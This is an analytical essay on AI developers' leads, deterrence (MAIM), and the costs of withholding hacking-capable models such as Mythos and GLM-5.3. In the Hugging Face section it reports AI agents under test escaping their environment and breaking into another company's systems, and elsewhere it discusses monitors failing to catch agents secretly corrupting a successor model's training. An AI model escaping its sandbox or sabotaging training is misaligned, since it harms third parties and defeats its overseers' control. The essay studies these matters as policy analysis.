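*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect that once a developer has fully automated its research, the pace of that research will depend only on how good its AI systems are at it. The developer with the best systems would improve them fastest, so its lead could only grow. Amodei makes the claim more cautiously, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*,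 quote this as evidence that AI companies are planning for such an advantage.

A developer's lead in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one always six months behind. If the leader works at ten times today's pace for six months, the follower will be behind by what would be five years of progress at today's pace. It will still reach each capability six months after the leader, so the leader's exclusive period for each capability will be no longer than before, though the leader can do much more in that time.

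Copying also limits how far a leader can get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does some research of its own and also learns from the leader. In the main example, learning from the leader closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Gan's developers accelerate, but a version with steady speeds is easier to follow. Suppose the leader adds one unit of capability a month, and the follower's own research adds 0.2. The gap stops growing when copying makes up the other 0.8 units:

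0.106 × gap = 0.8, so gap ≈ 7.5 units, or seven and a half months

If the leader halves the rate at which rivals copy it, the gap settles at about 15 months. If it prevents copying altogether, the gap grows by 0.8 units every month without limit. The dominance doctrine therefore works only if the leader both does research faster and prevents nearly all copying.

Gan also considers a leader that stops research, for instance to use what it already has. A follower six months behind would then need 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates for any real country.

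*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that companies could slow their followers considerably by keeping research methods secret, but predicts that cheaper models will still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress.

### Evidence on automated research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years. Their co-authors on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

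The share of the work that AI does is rising very fast, but 26 per cent does not yet imply a runaway lead. If AI finished that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues more formally that making AI researchers cheaper to run eventually stops helping much unless the share of tasks they can do also grows, because the tasks they cannot do hold up everything else.

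Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Economists use a number, r, to measure how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but fades if r is below 1, even though the AI workforce keeps growing. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

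Limits on computing power and training time could also well hinder the acceleration. Experiments need computing power, and the evidence on whether a shortage would stop the acceleration is mixed. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a holder with a 143-day lead, as in the Mythos case, could complete one training run before its rivals caught up, but not two in succession. It could make quicker improvements to a model it had already trained, though nobody knows how much these can achieve.

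People also still direct the research. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The AI Security Institute agrees in its *Technical primer* of 30 November that people set the priorities. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the digital biologist Peter Bentley called the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself "nonsense" unless it could also improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. Chan and colleagues accept that testing in fields such as biology could be slow, but AI research happens mostly on computers, where a system can often check its results at once.

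The Mythos case is a small test. Anthropic could use its new models for its own research from February, but OpenAI still caught up on hacking within months, and Zhipu nearly did. Partial automation of research did not make the April lead permanent, though American companies are still ahead overall.

The longer-term trend is less clear than people on either side suggest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that leads last. It cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Elbaum cites a lead of 2.7 per cent from the 2026 edition. If Stanford measured both in the same way, the gap had stopped closing by early 2025 but had not grown much since.

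### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals may try to end a lead they think could become permanent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would sabotage any project close to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

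In their scenario, a state that automated its AI research might keep its lead "for years—or indefinitely" and use it to build weapons nobody else could resist. It might also lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would prepare to damage the project. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail. If that did not work, they could openly attack data centres and power plants through computer networks, bomb them, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The hope is that a state that expects this will not seek sole possession of superintelligence. In Snyder's terms, this is mostly deterrence by denial, though threats against targets unrelated to AI would be deterrence by punishment.

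MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying them would be slow and extremely expensive, and recommend agreements not to try. They want each side to explain in advance how it would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves ordinary customers. MAIM also requires keeping powerful chips from governments and groups that would not respond rationally to threats.

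MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from an American AI safety institute, tests the plan against seven conditions for deterrence:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The threatening state can tell when the rival crosses it.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has a credible ability to carry out the threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened damage outweighs what the rival could gain.
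7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

MIRI thinks the plan fails mainly because of its red line. Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at fully automated AI research, but automation increases gradually. Anthropic reports that AI completed 1 per cent of its research work in March and 26 per cent in August. A rival could hardly have threatened war over the March figure, and the August figure was still well short of full automation. A company can continue in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that a state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain them, and would need them to know when sabotage was justified.

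Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals could begin with mild sabotage and gradually make their limits clear. This is a reasonable answer if progress is slow enough for both sides to interpret each attack correctly. A government that mistakes an accident for sabotage could still escalate.

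The other main objection is that the threat of sabotage is not credible. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project, because developers can go back to a saved version of the model and an attack is unlikely to reach all of their chips. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state gains little by giving in to the threat, because the worst that successful sabotage would do is end the project, and stopping would end it too.

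Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and refusing all inspections would reveal its intentions. A delay also matters more against a short lead than MIRI's objection suggests. Sabotage cannot permanently prevent superintelligence, but it can cancel a six-month lead if it sets the leader back six months while the saboteur keeps working.

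In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent). It would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25 per cent that all three happen.

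Delaney also notes that China might not bother with sabotage if it expected to follow closely behind, perhaps by stealing the weights. A rival that expects to match Mythos Preview in five months has much less reason to bomb a data centre than one that expects to fall behind forever. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage as a threat against bids for dominance. A company that withholds one contested capability is not making such a bid, though it may appear to be if the capability is AI research.

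### Restraint and the belief that a lead is temporary

How long rivals expect a lead to last can affect how much risk they take, even if they are wrong. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can either develop human-level AI normally or rush and take less care. The first to succeed gets a larger reward. If both think this reward outweighs the risks of rushing, both rush, even when they would be better off if neither did. Countries that expect the follower to have the same system soon should see less reward in being first, and so be less tempted to rush. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage dangerous in itself. They want the United States to become resilient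 enough to avoid disaster however AI develops.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States, if it got far ahead, could avoid frightening a rival into a preventive war. For example, it could publicly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, or write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow.

Such promises are hard to believe. A country may keep its word only while others can punish it for breaking it. Its leaders may also be replaced, or their aims may change once domination becomes possible. A government that intended to attack could make the same promises while it waited to become strong enough.

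Patell and Guest think these problems are less severe if the rival expects the lead to be temporary. The rival then only needs to believe that the United States will keep its promise until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. That belief might be enough to keep the rival from starting a war.

The argument covers only the weaker side's reasons for war. A temporary lead can also tempt the stronger side to act before the lead ends. A rival that expects this won't find it very reassuring that the lead will end in a year, because the danger may be greatest near the end of that year. The United States was in the stronger side's position in the late 1940s.

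### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted a little over four years, more than ten times as long as the 143 days in the Mythos case.

American predictions of how soon another country could build an atomic bomb varied widely. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised the government that a capable country could catch up with the United States in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

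The scientists were closest, probably because they knew the basic physics was not secret. The explosions over Japan proved that a bomb would work, and an official American report in August 1945 described the project in general terms. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union much more detail, and its first bomb closely followed the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

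The effects of the US nuclear monopoly are less certain. The bombs contributed to Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war also contributed. The surrender was a lasting result, since it was not undone when the Soviet Union got the bomb.

The monopoly was less useful against the Soviet Union itself. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. The bombers that the United States sent to Britain during the blockade were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The United States had few of these bombs for most of the period: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The monopoly may have made Stalin more reluctant to attack the airlift that supplied Berlin, and it probably gave Western Europeans more confidence when they formed the NATO alliance with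 the United States in April 1949. NATO outlasted the monopoly, but fear of the Soviet army might have produced an alliance without the monopoly.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government did not follow this advice. The Soviet Union worked as fast as it could to end the monopoly, but did not attack to prevent it. This fits Patell and Guest's argument, though the Soviet Union had other good reasons not to attack, since it was exhausted by war and its opponent had atomic bombs.

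The American atomic monopoly differs from a lead in software in several ways. The Soviet Union stole the bomb's design but still had to find uranium, build reactors and factories, and produce more plutonium for every further bomb. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 needs only rented computers to run it. In the 1940s a criminal gang had no hope of matching a government, whereas GLM-5.3 became available to governments and gangs at the same time. American aircraft detected the end of the atomic monopoly within days by picking up radioactive dust from the Soviet test, but a company can finish training a model without anyone outside noticing.

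The United States kept its nuclear advantage after its monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five, because the Americans had more factories and had started earlier. Computing power is a partial equivalent in AI. According to Elbaum, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's most advanced AI computing capacity and China has 15 per cent. If both countries had equal models, the United States could still run about five times as many copies. But that advantage would come from its chips, so the United States would have it even if it had never withheld a model.

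## What withholding costs those left without access

Anthropic chose to give up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, but the hospitals, companies and governments it kept out had no say in what they lost. Defenders without the model may stay exposed to attack, and allied countries may go without a tool they need for their own security. Customers may move to a supplier that cannot cut them off. The companies and officials who hand out access also gain power over everyone who wants it. The evidence is much better for some of these four drawbacks than for others.

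### Defenders outside the chosen group

A small hospital outside Project Glasswing still benefited if a partner fixed a flaw in Linux, because it could install the fix like anyone else. But no partner was going to look for flaws in the booking system that a local contractor had written for that one hospital. The hospital's own staff would have to do that, and they got a comparable model only when Zhipu published GLM-5.3, at the same time as criminals did. The hospital therefore missed the head start of up to 143 days that Anthropic's partners had.

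In the meantime, the hospital's staff could still use Anthropic's Opus models to look for flaws. They mainly lacked the ability to build exploits, which would have helped them decide what to fix first.

The best-documented case of a defender going without help is Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Axios reports. An investigator's questions about malicious code presumably look a lot like an attacker's. A company as well known as Hugging Face could probably have qualified for vetted access, but a company responding to a break-in is unlikely to want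 to stop and apply.

Zhipu promoted GLM-5.3 to defenders like these. Baptista and Chen report that it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control them. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and to let maintainers scan their code with a GLM model. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws by the launch, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. Its count of these serious flaws is about a tenth of the number Anthropic had credited to its own programme by May.

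Price is the strongest part of Zhipu's case. GLM-5.3 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Mythos 5. If both models need about the same number of tokens for a job, a small team can get roughly 11 times as much work from GLM-5.3 for the same money. Running the model on the team's own hardware is harder. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at half a byte each its weights take up about 375 gigabytes. A two-person security team would probably rent it from a provider.

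But Zhipu could have offered small teams a cheap hosted service without publishing the weights. Publishing them helped attackers just as much as it helped those teams. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a closed competitor, but the argument does not depend on his motives. Publishing weights also cannot be undone, whereas a developer that has made its access list too short can add names the next day.

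This is a good reason to wait when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, but a much weaker one once another developer has published an equally capable model. A hosted service also has drawbacks for defenders, as Hugging Face discovered, because the provider can refuse a request or misjudge who is asking.

### Allies and middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Germany or Canada that have money and influence but no leading AI developer. Soon after the April announcement, Fox pointed out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that no company or government in Europe or any other middle power was a known member of Project Glasswing. Europeans lost little by waiting some months for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but Fox thought that waiting for Mythos was much more serious because it affected national and economic security. Fox noted that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had given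 a similar warning.

Anthropic named only 11 of the about fifty organisations with access, so the others may have included some Europeans. The British AI Security Institute also tested the model, though testing does not itself secure infrastructure such as power stations. German hospitals benefited from fixes to Windows and Linux as much as American ones did.

Anthropic's expansion of the programme abroad in June improved allies' position, but the Commerce Department's order then made it much worse. A European power company that joined in the expansion had the model for at most ten days before losing it. The company presumably regained access only at the end of the month, after about 100 American organisations had.

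Losing a tool for less than three weeks does fairly little harm. Knowing that it can happen again harms allies more. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that the order exposed how much other countries depend on American permission, and that some may choose Chinese AI as a result.

Fox wants middle powers to bargain for guaranteed access, using something the United States needs as leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. They would have to make the deal with the American government, because the June order overrode whatever Anthropic had promised its customers.

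### Customers who want a supplier that cannot cut them off

Companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost the model overnight in June. They could not have lost downloaded weights running on their own computers that way. Two days after the American order, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) said that Zhipu had turned the ban into a selling point. But it advised readers not to move working systems to GLM-5.2 until someone independent had tested it, and noted that the promised security of supply would begin only when people could download the weights.

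They could do so within days, and the model they got, GLM-5.2, was strong. CAISI later judged that it was probably better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. Customers looking for an alternative therefore had one, but this does not show how many switched.

The best usage figure is for the later model, *GLM-5.3*. Its download page showed 410,074 downloads in a month, and other people had published 37 compressed versions. This is a lot of interest, but the download count can include repeated and automated downloads, and it leaves out everyone who used the model through a hosting company. It also doesn't show where the users were or what they had used before. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after the American government lifted its restrictions, so many people may have downloaded it simply because it was good.

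Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because safeguards on American models blocked its requests. It is an American company, so it was not shut out as a foreign rival. Investors did not seem to expect a rush of paying customers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Zhipu's shares fell by nearly 4 per cent on the day it announced the model, and that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence called the company's finances "completely unsustainable". The share price is a poor measure of use, though, because people who run free weights themselves pay Zhipu nothing.

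The claim that the June order drove customers to China therefore rests mainly on predictions. A better test would compare Chinese models' share of paid use outside the United States before 12 June and after 1 July. The result would still be hard to interpret, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in the same week as the order and would have won some customers anyway.

Downloaded weights also give customers only partial protection. If Zhipu went bankrupt, or China banned it from publishing its next model, its customers could keep using GLM-5.3 for as long as they liked, but they would fall further behind users of newer models every few months.

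### Power over access

Anthropic's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products. A start-up competing with them had to do without the model its larger rivals were using. Anthropic chose the partners itself, and its choices affected who could compete. It may have had good reasons for each choice, since these companies protect many customers.

A company that controls access can also change what customers get without telling them. Fable 5 normally displayed a notice when its safeguards sent a question to an older model. But the Stimson Center notes that, at first, users whose questions looked like attempts at distillation got the weaker answer with no warning. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. In those two days, an honest researcher could have drawn conclusions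 from the older model's answers without knowing it.

The government's power raises a similar worry. Given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, the Stimson Center warns that officials can use safety measures to punish a company that displeases them. It says Amazon, one of Anthropic's launch partners, alerted the White House to the jailbreak behind the June order.

Anthropic has since proposed its own law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the law would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Having one agency in charge makes it clear who is responsible, but that department also wrote the June letter, and a company that thought it was being punished would have little recourse outside the courts.

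Rivals working towards the same capability limit a developer's power to decide who has access to it. Anthropic could decide who had a model like Mythos Preview only until OpenAI and Zhipu caught up. This power lasts longer if the later developers also restrict their models, or if one agency approves every developer's customers.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The Stimson Center thinks governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack, and should support open models. It argues that restrictions work only in the very short term. In June it cited an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, that open models were six to nine months behind, and expected an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. GLM-5.3 arrived two months later, so its forecast was too cautious.

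It also argues that restrictions take money and attention away from defence. Its best example is the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the cyber defence agency CISA in 2027, while other officials were busy with export controls and model reviews. The proposal is good evidence that the government was neglecting defence, but weak evidence that restrictions were to blame, because refusing to sell a model costs taxpayers very little and the administration might have wanted the cut anyway.

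In the Mythos case, the restriction and the repairs also helped each other. Mozilla was able to repair Firefox before criminals had a comparable model partly because Anthropic had not sold Mythos Preview to everyone. More money for CISA and maintainers would have let them do more during the months of restricted access.

Poorer countries can adapt open models cheaply to their own languages and needs, and China gains influence if it supplies the models. Open models also let scientists repeat one another's work and let users run a model without sending their data to anyone. The Stimson Center also says that many independent developers can find faults that a single company misses. This is truer of ordinary open-source programs than of model weights, because nobody can find a mistake by reading through 753 billion numbers, but outsiders can still test an open model in ways its developer did not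 think of.

The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. It mainly objects to making such restrictions a habit, which less scrupulous companies could use to control who gets AI and what answers they receive.

### Waiting periods for the developer's own use

While a company withholds a model from the public, it can use the model to build the next one. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes speed limits on this process, known as recursive self-improvement, as one of five principles for legislation. A company would be barred from using a frontier model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days after training it.

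Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. Even on his optimistic assumption that dangerous AI is six model generations away, the waits would add only 84 days in total. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety and security research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

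The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports a waiting period, but in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) he proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. The developer could first take as long as it liked to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse dangerous requests. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also on sale.

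The proposals would have had very different effects in 2026. Suppose Anthropic finished training its first Mythos-class model at the end of February. With a 14-day wait, it could have used the model to develop the next one from 14 March, and with Amodei's 90 days, from 29 May. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days would have started on 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale. Even ignoring the weeks that Fable was offline, they would have ended on 7 September, by which time anyone could download GLM-5.3.

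Amodei's proposal lets a developer keep a model private during the wait and afterwards. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, so the gap between its internal and public models could grow. Patel and those who would accept this gap disagree about whether it makes the public safer or only leaves people less able to judge what the developer is doing.

People who favour keeping the best models private worry that a determined user will eventually get past the safeguards and get help making a biological weapon. Patel replies that a company with safeguards this weak should certainly not let the model build its successor. If its monitors cannot catch a user making a weapon, they may also fail to catch AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training.

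This reply is only partly convincing. Stopping a malicious user and making sure a model works honestly for its developer are different problems. A model could always work honestly for Anthropic's engineers and still be easy for a stranger to trick, so using it privately would be much safer than selling it. But the two problems overlap where the company relies on the same monitors for both.

Patel's argument about incentives is stronger. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, such as designing an interface and training the model to make slides. A company that cares mainly about reaching superintelligence first may stop releasing its models. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel citing a leaked investor letter's estimate that Anthropic's share of all Claude use had risen from less than a tenth in the first half of the year to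 about a third. If this trend continues, the public and governments will know less and less about the most important models.

AdamYedidia is largely persuaded but doubts, with good reason, that 90 days of public use without incident would show that a model is safe to use for AI research. Customers mostly ask for ordinary work, so they would rarely put a model in a position to sabotage its successor. They also could not judge any ability the safeguards blocked, which in Fable's case was the hacking ability that had worried people.

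Patel's rule could also make releases less safe. Each week spent on safeguards would delay the developer's own research by a week, so the developer would have a new reason to finish them quickly. A law would therefore need to set a minimum standard for safeguards as well as a minimum time in public. An American law would also not bind Zhipu.

### What would make a temporary restriction fairer

A developer or government could reduce these harms by publishing its criteria for access, saying what will end the restriction, letting outsiders review its decisions, and giving more defenders access. These steps were only partly taken in the 2026 cases.

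| Case | How users got access | What ended it | Outside review | Wider admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos models | Anthropic picked members; applications from October | Safeguards, for the public version; no end date for full hacking ability | Outsiders tested the models; Anthropic decided who got them | About 50 organisations, then 200, then applicants who qualify |
| June order | Officials chose whom to exempt | Officials withdrew it after 18 days | A customer sued | About 100 American organisations first |
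| GPT-5.6 | The government approved each customer | General launch after 13 days | The government saw the model beforehand | About 20 companies, then everyone |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu picked partners | A wait of about two weeks, announced in advance | Chosen partners tested the model | Everyone, including attackers |

If a company published its criteria for access, a hospital would know what it has to do to qualify, and it would be easier to notice if the company favoured its friends. Sensible criteria would prioritise organisations whose software many people depend on and that can fix the flaws they find. But impostors could also use the published criteria to work out what to fake.

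Outside reviewers in 2026 mostly assessed how dangerous the models were. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says evaluators placed inside the companies see less than employees do, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will have much force. Decisions about access should be easier to review, since a reviewer would need only the applications and the reasons for refusing them, not details of how the model works.

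Giving more defenders access to the model increases the risk of a leak, but defenders do not always need access themselves. A developer can scan the hospital's booking system and send the hospital a report, much as Zhipu offered to do for open-source maintainers. The hospital would have to trust the developer with its code, and somebody would still have to check the findings.

Zhipu had the clearest end date, but it came too soon for defenders to do much. A restriction could instead end when a freely available model reaches a stated score on a hacking test. From then on, withholding that level of ability does little to stop criminals and still burdens honest users. In Zhipu's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent, so Anthropic still had something to withhold in September. But it could have relaxed Fable 5's safeguards for work that GLM-5.3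 already did well. Attackers would have gained little, because they could do that work with GLM-5.3 on their own computers, where Anthropic could not watch them.
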